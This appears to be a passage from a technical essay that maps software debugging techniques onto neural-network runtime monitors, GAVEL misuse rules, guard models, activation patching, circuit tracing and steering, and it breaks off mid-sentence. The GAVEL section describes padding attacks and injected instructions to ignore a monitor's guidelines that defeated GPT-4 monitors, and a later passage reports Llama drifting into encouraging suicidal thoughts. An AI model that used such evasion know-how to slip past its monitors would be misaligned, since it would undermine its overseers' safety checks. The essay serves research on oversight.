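Recording only whether a neuron is on or off discards a lot of information. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor that instead stores the smallest and largest value each neuron takes on the correctly classified training images of a class. This is Daikon's range template applied to neurons. With two neurons, the ranges form a rectangle, or box. In the paper's example, five training inputs give values from 0 to 0.04 on one neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on another. The monitor accepts a new input that produces (0.03, 0.35) and rejects one that produces (0.03, 0.45). A box needs two numbers per neuron and works with any activation function.

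A single box can contain a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with five points. Three lie on the left, at (0.1, 0.5), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.2, 0.8), and two lie on the right, at (0.6, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.3). The box around all five runs from 0.1 to 1.0 horizontally and from 0.2 to 1.0 vertically, so it would accept (0.9, 0.9), which is far from all of them. If the engineer first clusters the points into left and right and draws a box around each cluster, the two boxes together cover an eighth of that area and exclude (0.9, 0.9). Henzinger and colleagues also cluster the points before drawing boxes.

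Henzinger and colleagues show that a warning can prove the network's prediction wrong, rather than only flag the input as novel, if the boxes for the predicted class have converged. Convergence means that no further input of that class would enlarge the boxes, so any input outside them cannot belong to the class. But this is a claim about every input the network could receive, and a finite set of examples cannot establish it. Until the boxes converge, according to Henzinger and colleagues, a false warning is a sign that the monitor needs more training data.

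Boxes also reject more normal inputs as the number of neurons grows. If a box is built from 1,000 examples, a new example of the same kind has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum on any given neuron. If the neurons vary independently, the monitor will reject about 8% of normal inputs when it watches 40 neurons, and 99.97% when it watches 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream.

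Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a count:

score = the smallest number of values outside their range, over all boxes for the predicted class

In the example with 4,096 neurons, a normal input would exceed about eight ranges, so an engineer could set the threshold well above eight. Counting also makes it practical to watch several layers at once. In an image classifier, some layers scan the picture piece by piece. For these, the monitor records summaries, such as the share of positions at which a feature is active, so that moving an object within the picture changes them little.

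Yahiaoui and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 kinds of object. The monitor had to tell apart new photographs from those sets and images of other kinds. The table gives the AUROC.

| Training set and layers watched | Clearly different images, such as digits and textures | Similar photographs of other objects |
|---|---|---|
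| CIFAR-10, one layer | 0.925 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10, several layers | 0.945 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100, one layer | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| CIFAR-100, several layers | 0.880 | 0.775 |

Monitoring more layers helped most with images that were clearly different from the training set. For photographs similar to it, the extra layers made little difference on CIFAR-10 and slightly worsened results on CIFAR-100. The similar cases matter more for oversight. For example, Google DeepMind's probes had to distinguish cyberattack requests from defensive ones.

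### Learning from recorded errors

A monitor can also learn what errors look like from examples. Wu and colleagues build one set of boxes from a classifier's correct decisions and another from its incorrect ones. The monitor accepts a new input if it falls only in boxes for correct decisions, marks it as uncertain if it falls in both kinds, and rejects it otherwise. A large overlap between the two sets means that either the boxes are too coarse or the network does not separate correct from incorrect decisions at that layer. The monitor compares each decision with past data because the network has no specification.

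*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the closest counterpart to Daikon. The tool runs a network on many inputs, records the values of the neurons in one layer and notes whether each output has some property, such as being correct. It then trains a decision tree to predict that property through yes-or-no questions about single neurons. Each path through the tree that leads to only one outcome becomes a rule such as "if these neurons have these values, the output has this property". The tool can also try to prove that a rule holds for every input that meets its condition.

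On a network for MNIST, one of these rules sets twelve limits on the values in the last layer. Every new image that satisfied the rule was a 5 that the network recognised correctly, and the rule covered 78% of such images. This accuracy is partly expected, because the largest value in the last layer determines the network's answer. Another rule, which sets seven limits on the values in the layer before, is more useful for finding faults because it describes images that the network gets wrong. Of the new images that matched this rule, 80% were errors, and the rule caught 30% of all errors. It had caught 50% in training, so part of the pattern was a coincidence of the 54 training errors it was based on.

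Some evidence links unusual activity to errors in language models too. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) compares the sets of neurons that were active while a model wrote different answers to problems from a mathematics competition. The answers formed clusters, and incorrect ones tended to lie at the edges. This method compares each answer with the model's other answers rather than with its training data, so a mistake that the model makes every time would look normal.

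### Rules over concepts: GAVEL

Inferred invariants can work without anyone knowing what the neurons mean, but a person writing a rule has to refer to something they understand. In *I Like the Way You Think!*, Sellam, Lin and colleagues explored this with a tiny network that evaluates logical expressions such as `1|0&1&1`. They hand-wrote a simple machine that performs the same task, then trained a classifier to read the machine's current state from the network's activations. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time. They hoped to use such matches to install "dynamic assertions", which would report when a network departs from the logic it appeared to have learned.

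A person can list combinations of concepts that should not occur together in a conversation, even though nobody can write out the full rules for holding one. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models, borrowing from cybersecurity, where defenders share written rules for recognising attacks.

GAVEL's rules refer to 23 "cognitive elements", each with its own definition:

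| Kind | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the user | 7 | click or enter something, provide something, send or transfer something |
| Tasks | 3 | create content, build trust |
| Behaviours | 6 | threaten, pretend to be human, flatter |
| Topics | 7 | taxation, personal information, payment tools |

To train a detector for these elements, Rozenfeld and colleagues collected 300 short texts for each. For "threaten", they collected threatening sentences, told the model to think about making threats while revising each one, and recorded its activations as it wrote the revision. This gave clearer signals than having the model only read the sentences. They took the activations from the attention blocks in the middle and later layers, which worked better than the MLP blocks (detecting 95.5% of cases on average, compared with 82.3%).

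The detector is a small recurrent network, which reads its input in order and carries a summary forward. It processes the conversation in segments of five tokens and outputs 23 separate probabilities, so it can report several elements at once. Although each of its training texts illustrates a single element, some tokens showed more than one element in 54% of the malicious conversations it detected.

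The rules themselves are ordinary Boolean logic. GAVEL keeps a list of the elements that have appeared in a window of recent tokens, which in the experiments was usually the whole conversation. It then checks each rule against the list. The rule for phishing, in which a scammer tricks people into giving away information, is:

```
refuse if create_content
       AND (click OR provide OR personal_information)
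```

This rule triggers a refusal if the model has created content and, in the same window, has also told someone to click or enter something, told someone to provide something, or dealt with personal information. Rules can also specify other responses, such as stopping the model or steering its activations.

Anyone can inspect such a rule and see what it leaves out. The phishing rule doesn't mention deception, so even a perfect detector would flag a harmless newsletter with a "click here to register" link. People can also make mistakes when writing rules. Rozenfeld and colleagues' formula for the phishing rule includes the instruction to provide something, but their readable version has the instruction to grant access instead. Such a discrepancy would be much harder to notice in a trained classifier.

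### GAVEL's test results

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content, election propaganda and romance scams. For each, they had 150 conversations containing the misuse (50 of them reserved for setting thresholds) and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. The table gives average results with Mistral-7B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse a method catches and the share of harmless conversations it lets through.

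| Method | What it does | Balanced accuracy | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Applies rules to 23 elements | 0.96 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Reads the text | 0.93 | 3% |
| Activation classifier | Detects each kind of misuse directly | 0.92 | 7% |
| RepBending | Trains the model to refuse | 0.87 | 2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Reads the text | 0.69 | 0% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to refuse | 0.69 | 6% |
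| JBShield | Projects activations onto directions | 0.63 | 1% |
| CAST | Projects activations onto directions | 0.59 | 60% |
| Google's Perspective service | Reads the text | 0.55 | 2% |

Many of these methods were built for other purposes. RepBending and Circuit Breakers change how a model behaves, so the researchers counted a refusal as a detection. The moderation services enforce their own policies, which may not cover election propaganda or romance scams, while GAVEL had a rule for every kind of misuse in the test. The activation classifier is the fairest comparison because it reads attention outputs, as GAVEL does, and trains on the same nine kinds of misuse. It flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, and GAVEL flagged none. This supports the argument for breaking a kind of misuse into parts, since a classifier trained on whole phishing conversations may also learn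 to react to their subject matter.

GAVEL's false positive rate is not near zero in all of the paper's tests. It was 14% for e-commerce scams and 9% for racism in a separate comparison of activation sources, using the same attention outputs. The researchers also ran GAVEL on ordinary conversations unrelated to the nine kinds of misuse. It flagged 0.8% of those from DialogueSum, a set of everyday dialogues, but 8.8% of those from UltraChat, where users ask an assistant for information and help. The activation classifier flagged only 3% of the UltraChat conversations. GAVEL therefore did better than the classifier on harmless conversations that resembled the misuse, but worse on general requests, which make up most of what a chatbot receives.

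The test conversations are also artificial. GPT-4.1 wrote all the misuse conversations, and GPT-5 checked them. GPT-4.1 also wrote the training texts for the elements, so the detector may have learned how that model writes a threat, which may differ from how a scammer writes one. Rozenfeld and colleagues did try three existing datasets, using an automated tool to write new elements and rules from the datasets' descriptions. The resulting detectors caught 91% to 98% of the cases involving political risk and hate speech, but 76% of those involving phishing. They don't report false positive rates for these tests.

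The researchers also compared GAVEL with GPT-4, which judged the conversations by the same definitions. The two did about equally well on unaltered conversations. Padding the harmful content with unrelated chat reduced GPT-4's detection rate to between 0% and 55%, depending on the kind of misuse, while GAVEL still caught at least 86%. GAVEL resists padding because an element needs to appear only once anywhere in the window, as with a probe that takes the maximum score over a text. When the attacker added instructions to ignore the monitor's guidelines, GPT-4 often followed them. GAVEL's results hardly changed because its detector does not follow instructions. However, these attacks were aimed at monitors that read text. The researchers did not try to make a model carry out a scam while keeping its elements below GAVEL's thresholds.

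### How small errors add up in a long window

A rule that looks back over a whole conversation also accumulates the detector's mistakes, as a probe's maximum score does over a long prompt. In the definitions of *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), the first token whose score reaches the threshold is the alarm for the whole response. A detector can therefore be right about nearly every token and still wrong about most conversations. Suppose it wrongly reports an element on 0.1% of tokens, and its mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance that the element falsely appears at least once is

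1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

To bring this down to 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in 100,000 tokens.

Combining elements changes the result in both directions. `AND` makes a rule harder to set off by accident, and `OR` makes it easier. If all 23 elements have the same error rate and their mistakes are independent, a conversation of 1,000 tokens gives these chances:

| Condition | Chance that it is falsely met |
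|---|---|
| One particular element | 63% |
| Two particular elements joined by `AND` | 40% |
| Any of three elements joined by `OR` | 95% |
| The phishing rule, when no element is really present | 60% |
| The phishing rule, when the model really is creating content | 95% |

The last row is the most worrying. People constantly ask chatbots to create content, so innocent requests often satisfy half of the phishing rule, and any one of three mistakes is then enough to satisfy the other half.

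Real errors cluster because neighbouring tokens have similar activations. If the same number of errors came in runs of ten tokens, the chance of falsely detecting an element at least once would fall from 63% to about 10%. GAVEL's 8.8% on UltraChat suggests that its errors are rarer than in this example, strongly clustered, or both.

A shorter window would also help with rules that use `AND`, since the mistakes would have to fall close together to trigger the rule. With a window of 100 tokens, two given elements would be falsely detected together in at most 19% of 1,000-token conversations, compared with 40% when the window covers the whole conversation. But in a romance scam, the scammer may build trust over many messages before asking for money, and a short window would miss the connection. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave better windows to future work.

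To make rules less brittle, GAVEL can combine the probabilities of a rule's elements into one score instead of treating each element as present or absent. For two elements joined by `AND`, the score is the square root of the product. If one element has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.01, the score is about 0.09, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.46, so one confident detection can't make up for a missing element. The score doesn't solve the problem of long windows, though, because each additional token is another chance for the missing element to score high by mistake.

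### Assertions on outputs alone

An assertion can check a model's inputs and outputs instead of its activations. In the late 2010s, Daniel Kang and colleagues at Stanford University developed short functions that do this, which they called model assertions. A typical rule for video requires that an object not vanish for a single frame and then return. A car detector that finds a car in frames 1 and 3 but not in frame 2 has probably made a mistake. Henzinger and colleagues note that model assertions can express this kind of requirement, that labels stay stable over time. The programmer doesn't need access to the network's internals, so such rules also work with closed commercial models, but they miss any mistake that is consistent from frame to frame.

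Exact rules about text, such as a limit on length, are just as easy to check. For the many inexact rules, companies use guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text breaks a policy. Some accept the policy as written text along with the text to judge. This would be the most convenient form of assertion, because anyone could change the rule by editing a sentence.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the written rule affects a detector's verdict. In one example, the rule says a company must delete personal data within 90 days, and the company kept data for 400 days. A guard model correctly flagged the case. It also flagged the case when the researchers replaced the rule with an unrelated one, and when they removed the rule. They found the same "rule blindness" in every guard model and activation probe they tested.

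Some of these detectors never receive the rule, so they could not have used it. Latent Policy Guard receives the rule and identified the relevant clause in 91% to 95% of cases, but its verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the behaviour.

Ordinary benchmarks can hide this problem. Sadhu and colleagues found that in four of seven public compliance benchmarks, a program that only counts words, without seeing the rule, could separate most violations from permitted cases. They therefore built a test that pairs each of two rules with each of two scenarios, so neither the rule nor the scenario alone reveals the answer. For example, one rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days, and the other might require it to keep the data for at least a year. Keeping data for 400 days breaks the first rule and satisfies the second, and deleting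 it after 60 days does the reverse. A detector that uses only the scenario will be right half the time. The fast detectors failed this test, while a model that reasoned step by step before answering passed.

GAVEL avoids rule blindness differently. Its detector only recognises elements, and ordinary code then applies the rule, so editing the rule changes the verdict whenever the logic requires it. But a rule can refer only to elements that someone has trained the detector to recognise. None of GAVEL's 23 elements could express a limit of 90 days.

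## Fault isolation: swapping internal states between runs

When an assertion fails, an engineer learns that the state is wrong but not what made it wrong. One way to find the cause is to copy values between the failing run and a similar successful run until the outcome changes. Delta debugging automates this for programs. Activation patching is the equivalent for neural networks and replaces activations in one run with those from another.

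### A compiler crash

*Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2002) demonstrates delta debugging on a version of the GNU C compiler that crashed on one short program. The first step was to find which part of the input caused the crash. Zeller had already automated that search in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, in one case cutting 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla browser to 3. For the compiler, 21 tests narrowed the cause to the characters `+ 1.0`, and the compiler crashed only when they were present.

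Deleting `+ 1.0` is no repair, since people need to add numbers. To find the fault in the compiler, Zeller's tool pauses both runs at the same point, lists the values in memory that differ, and searches among them:

1. It copies half of the differing values from the failing run into the passing run and lets that run continue.
2. If the run now crashes in the same way as the failing run, the tool searches among the copied values. If the run finishes normally, the tool keeps the copied values and searches among the rest.
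3. If anything else happens, the test is "unresolved", and the tool tries other or smaller groups.
4. It stops when every remaining difference matters to the outcome.

The tool did this at three points in the run:

| Point in the run | Differing values | Tests | Cause that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the program | 1 | 0 | The name of the input file |
| Before the compiler combines instructions | 871 | 44 | An extra "plus" node in the compiler's internal tree |
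| Shortly before the crash | 1,224 | 15 | A pointer that makes the tree loop back on itself |

The rows form a chain of causes. The `+ 1.0` in the file produced a plus node, the plus node led to a loop in the tree, and the compiler followed the loop until it crashed.

At the second point, the tool began by copying 436 of the 871 differing values. The compiler stopped and reported an inconsistent state, and copying the other half didn't help either. If every test had given a clear result, about 10 tests would have been enough. In the worst case, with nearly every test unresolved, the search would have needed more than 760,000.

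A person still had to judge which states were wrong. The plus node was correct because the input contained an addition, but the loop was wrong because a tree should never contain one. The fault therefore lay between those two points. Further comparisons narrowed it to seven lines that rewrite (a + b) × c as a × c + b × c. The compiler had used the same memory for both copies of c, and the next version fixed this by making a separate copy.

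Zeller notes that the method can identify a value as a cause only if it differs between the two runs, and that it finds one cause where there may be several. He adds that it needs many tests when a large part of the state determines the outcome, as in numerical programs. A neural network is a numerical program, and its distributed representations spread information over many values.

### The same experiment on a network

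*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves its activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". In a third run, the researcher uses the corrupted prompt again, but with a hook that replaces one component's activations with those saved from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer.

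| Step | Delta debugging | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Choose two runs | Two inputs that differ by `+ 1.0` | Two prompts that differ by one name |
| Match the states | Same line and same chain of function calls | Same layer and same token position |
| Copy | A group of variables | Usually one component's activations |
| Judge the result | Pass, fail or unresolved | A number, usually between 0 and 1 |
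| Continue | Narrow the group | Repeat for every component and compare |

To get the number in the fourth row, let D be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The effect of a patch is

effect = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

Here is an example with invented scores:

| Run | Score for "Paris" | Score for "Rome" | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 10 | 4 |
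| Corrupted | 9 | 15 | −6 |
| Patched | 12 | 13 | −1 |

The effect is (−1 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.5, so the component restored half of the difference. A yes-or-no test would have missed this because the model would still answer "Rome".

Copying state is easier in a network than in a program. A memory address from one run is not valid in another, and copying a pointer by itself made the compiler crash immediately. Zeller therefore had to map everything the pointers led to and match data structures that had different shapes in the two runs. Activations contain no addresses, and two prompts with the same number of tokens produce activations of the same shape at every layer.

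Delta debugging copies hundreds of values together and then narrows the group. A typical patching experiment searches more crudely, testing each component separately. If the answer depends on two components and neither is enough alone, this method can miss both.

### Networks accept any mixture

Zeller was surprised by how often a program keeps working after someone replaces many of its variables with values from another run. When the mixed values make no sense, the program often aborts or does something that neither original run did, and the tool discards the test. A network has no such safeguard because it computes a probability for every token from whatever numbers it receives, so even a meaningless mixture produces an ordinary-looking result.

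The results depend heavily on the choice of replacement values. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for its key words instead of swapping in another name. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak of importance in the middle layers, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping names. In a second task, noise made one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) appear to harm the model's answers, although earlier work had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, but they call their evidence tentative.

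*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of locating behaviour in networks, uses values from a second real prompt so that each component receives a value it could actually produce. However, the combination of values may still be one that no prompt would produce. The box monitors described earlier could provide a substitute for "unresolved" by marking any patched run whose later activations leave their normal ranges, but this test would give the same false warnings as the monitors.

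Setting an activation to zero is a common shortcut that needs no second prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show why its effect is hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron has the value a on one prompt and a′ on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and m is halfway between them. They define the dose of a replacement value v as

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the partner prompt. Here is what setting two invented neurons to zero would do:

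| Neuron | Value on this prompt | Value on the partner prompt | Dose at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Second | 1 | −3 | 0.5 |

Setting the first neuron to zero moves it well past its value on the partner prompt, but moves the second only a quarter of the way to its own value on that prompt. A researcher who zeroed both and compared the results would be comparing edits of very different strengths.

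### Parts that compensate for a removed part

The effect of removing a component can also understate its importance, because later components make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a language model with 7 billion weights. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. This happened even though the model was trained without randomly switching off parts of the network, which would encourage such backups.

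Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the compensation by comparing two changes:

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the component's direct contribution to it

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In experiments on several families of models, self-repair was common but incomplete on average. It also varied greatly from token to token, and removing a helpful head sometimes raised the score.

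Part of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from the rescaling step before the model computes its final scores. This step divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing a component often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Suppose the correct token's score was 15 and the divisor falls enough to scale everything up by 2%. The change in the score is then

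0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

The head contributed 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.21, even though no other component has responded.

Backups can almost hide a component's importance when it is removed. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help to copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers the margin between the two names, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

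Gong and colleagues find the backups by measuring each remaining head twice:

growth = effect of removing the head after the name movers are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

Ranking heads by this growth separated the eight known backups from the other 133 heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best method that examined only the intact model reached 0.665. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. The result therefore depends on removing the primary heads, and the method's main restriction is that somebody has to identify them first.

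Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on. They argue that the components were active all along, pushing against the one that was removed. Suppose a head adds 3 to the margin in favour of the right answer, and a later neuron adds

1 − 0.5 × (the head's output)

In the intact model, the neuron adds −0.5 and the margin is 2.5. Without the head, the neuron adds 1 and the margin is 1. The margin falls by 1.5 instead of 3, and the neuron seems to have switched from opposing the answer to supporting it, although the formula for its output hasn't changed.

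Ahmad and colleagues tested whether later parts of a network switch on as backups when earlier neurons are changed. They had four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons in steps and measured how 81 later parts of the networks responded. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the size of the change, whereas the contribution of a backup switching on would have stayed flat and then jumped. Among the 68, 52 opposed the main neurons' effect and 16 reinforced it. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three sizes of change also predicted the responses at sizes in between fairly well.

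This is good evidence against a sudden switch in that task. It is weaker evidence about how common such counterweights are, because the researchers had chosen parts that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. In the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern.

A counterweight is easier to find in advance than a completely dormant backup. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until someone removes the primary one. For counterweights, Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the strength of each response from the model's weights alone. On either account, a small effect from removing a component does not show that the component is unimportant, and a developer who disables the apparent source of a bad behaviour may find that other components keep it going.

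### Choosing suspects from written descriptions

Language models have often wrongly said that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, studied this error in 2024 with Monitor, its tool for inspecting a model's internal state. Monitor relies on written descriptions of neurons, as Steinhardt explains in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) supplied these descriptions for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so an investigator can search for neurons by topic.

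One possible cause is that the model treats the numbers as labels in a sequence, such as software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.8. An investigator could search for neurons whose descriptions mention such numbering, set those neurons to zero and count how many comparisons the model then gets right.

The result would need a fair comparison. Editing neurons for an unrelated topic that were equally active on these questions would be a harder test than editing random neurons, most of which have little influence on any one token. Even if the score clearly improved, the edit might only have shifted the model towards a sort of answer that was correct more often in the test.

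Searching by description also risks overfitting. An investigator with descriptions of hundreds of thousands of neurons can try many groups, and one may raise the score on a particular set of questions by luck. To guard against this, the investigator can choose the neurons using one set of questions and measure the improvement on another.

A test that sets neurons to zero would also differ from delta debugging, because it removes activity instead of copying it from a run that gave the right answer. Zeroing hundreds of neurons makes hundreds of edits of different strengths, as the dose calculation shows.

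### Tracing a chain of causes

Circuit tracing comes closer to Zeller's chain, because it follows the computation from the prompt to the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a substitute for the model's MLP blocks. Like a sparse autoencoder, the substitute uses features that people can interpret, but it imitates what the blocks compute instead of rebuilding their activations. The researchers then draw a graph for one prompt, in which each arrow from a feature s to a later feature t has the strength

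A = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

A feature's total input is the sum of the arrows leading to it. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features that promote its first letter, and those features contribute to a feature for "DAG".

Zeller established each link in his chain by experimenting on the real compiler, whereas the arrows in such a graph describe the substitute. When the largest substitute for an 18-layer model replaced all the original MLP blocks, it gave the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but this does not prove that the original model reached its output in the same way. They therefore treat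 each graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The substitute predicted the effects of an edit reasonably well one layer later but much less accurately over further layers, so long chains need more checking than short ones.

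The first graphs also treated attention as fixed, so they showed what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an explanation of attention patterns. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have collaborated to replicate and extend circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that also reads images, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph. Zeller's tool produced its chain automatically, and people only had to say which states were wrong.

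Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits, which are sets of connections that explain how a model performs a task. The test keeps the connections a method chose, replaces the values carried by all the others with those from a second prompt, and measures how much of the model's original behaviour remains. It repeats this for circuits of several sizes. The table gives the average gap between the circuit's behaviour and the model's on the task of choosing the right name, where 0 is best.

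| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| A faster approximation based on gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The approximation did far better than exact patching on Qwen. This may be because exact patching is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, or because it measures one connection at a time and may mispredict what happens when many change together. But a method that considers many connections at once did not come first either. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

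The benchmark also tests whether researchers can swap a single variable between runs. For example, a person adding 17 + 25 by hand carries a 1, but adding 30 + 47 involves no carry. If the researchers have found where the model stores the carry, copying its value from the second sum's run into the first's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

Methods differ in how they choose what to copy. The best one overall learns directions from examples of how each swap should change the answer. In Llama-3.1 8B, it produced the expected answer in 65% of swaps of the carry in addition at its best layer. It reached 99% when the variable was the answer to a multiple-choice science question. The low score for the carry could mean that the methods cannot isolate it cleanly, or that the model does not add the way people do on paper. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual entries of the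 activation vector. In the later competition, methods that allowed non-linear encodings improved the results substantially.

### From a location to a repair

Programmers locate a fault so they can edit the code there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same approach works for facts stored in language models. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, they used patching with noise to estimate which layers carried the information. They then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights in one layer so that the model would give a new, false answer, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

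Knowing which layers carried a fact barely helped predict where edits would succeed. At layer 6, where these edits are usually made, the correlation between the patching results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this to only 94.8%. Average scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little failure to predict. However, Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, other measures of success and a second way of locating facts.

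Many layers may be able to store a given fact, and some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can then override what another layer contributes. If so, patching can correctly identify where the information is and still be a poor guide to where to change it.

An edit that works is also weak evidence that its location was special. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined a method that makes a model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The method used probes to choose the heads that best separate true answers from false ones. With the original, simple edits, the chosen heads worked much better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each location. With these edits, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the chosen set, and both did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Editing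 a single head also matched fine-tuning for 5 of the 24 heads they picked at random.

Programs can also be fixed in more than one place. Zeller notes that avoiding `+ 1.0`, removing plus nodes or breaking the loop would each have prevented the compiler's crash. The programmers chose to correct the faulty copy because they knew what the code was supposed to do, and this fix would prevent similar crashes without losing any function. Researchers have to judge a repair to a network by its results, including its effects on new inputs and on behaviour that should stay the same.

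The newer benchmarks do not show where to make a repair. Mueller and colleagues test whether a location predicts the effect of swapping activations, not whether a change to the weights there will last or generalise. IRepair, which concentrates repairs in the part of a model most responsible for an error, is more direct evidence for locating faults first. Its advantage over the standard approach could come from choosing the right part or from leaving most of the model alone. Making the same repair in equally small parts chosen at random would distinguish the two explanations.

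## Steering: changing the internal state of a running model

An engineer can change a variable in the middle of a run and let the program continue, as in the reset of `in_quote`. In GNU's example, the GDB command `set var width=47` stores 47 in the variable `width`. eCosCentric's *Debugging with GDB*, a copy of the debugger's manual, describes this as a way to learn "by experiment" whether a correction would make the rest of the run produce the right results. The change lasts only until the program ends.

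Engineers can also make lasting repairs to software while it runs. Linux server administrators, for example, can replace a faulty function in the kernel, the core of the operating system, without restarting the machine. Every later call to that function runs the new version.

Steering changes a network's activations during a forward pass. Researchers use it both to experiment on networks and to repair them, but it works better for experiments than for lasting repairs.

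### Three ways to edit an activation vector

Let h be the activation vector at some layer and token, and let v be the direction for a concept, scaled to length 1. The reading for that concept is then h · v. The table shows what each basic edit does to h = (3, 4) when v = (1, 0).

| Edit | New activations | New reading for the concept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a vector | h + αv | Old reading plus α | (5, 4) for α = 2 |
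| Remove a direction | h − (h · v)v | 0 | (0, 4) |
| Clamp a value | h + (τ − h · v)v | τ | (1, 4) for τ = 1 |

Adding a vector shifts the reading by the same amount for every input, even when the reading was already high. A clamp can instead act only when the reading crosses a limit. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes such a clamp, called activation capping. It uses a direction that points from the average of the other characters a model can play towards its default assistant character. If the reading along this direction falls below a minimum τ, the clamp raises it to τ, and otherwise it does nothing. The researchers found the normal range from 912,000 samples and set τ near the assistant's average reading, so the clamp probably also makes small changes to many ordinary answers. They had to clamp several layers at once to get a useful effect.

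The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping reduced this behaviour.

### Computing a steering vector from examples

A common recipe is contrastive activation addition. The researcher collects questions that each have two opposed answers, such as one that flatters the user's opinion and one that does not. The model reads each question with each answer, and the researcher records the residual stream at the answer. With N questions, the steering vector is the average difference:

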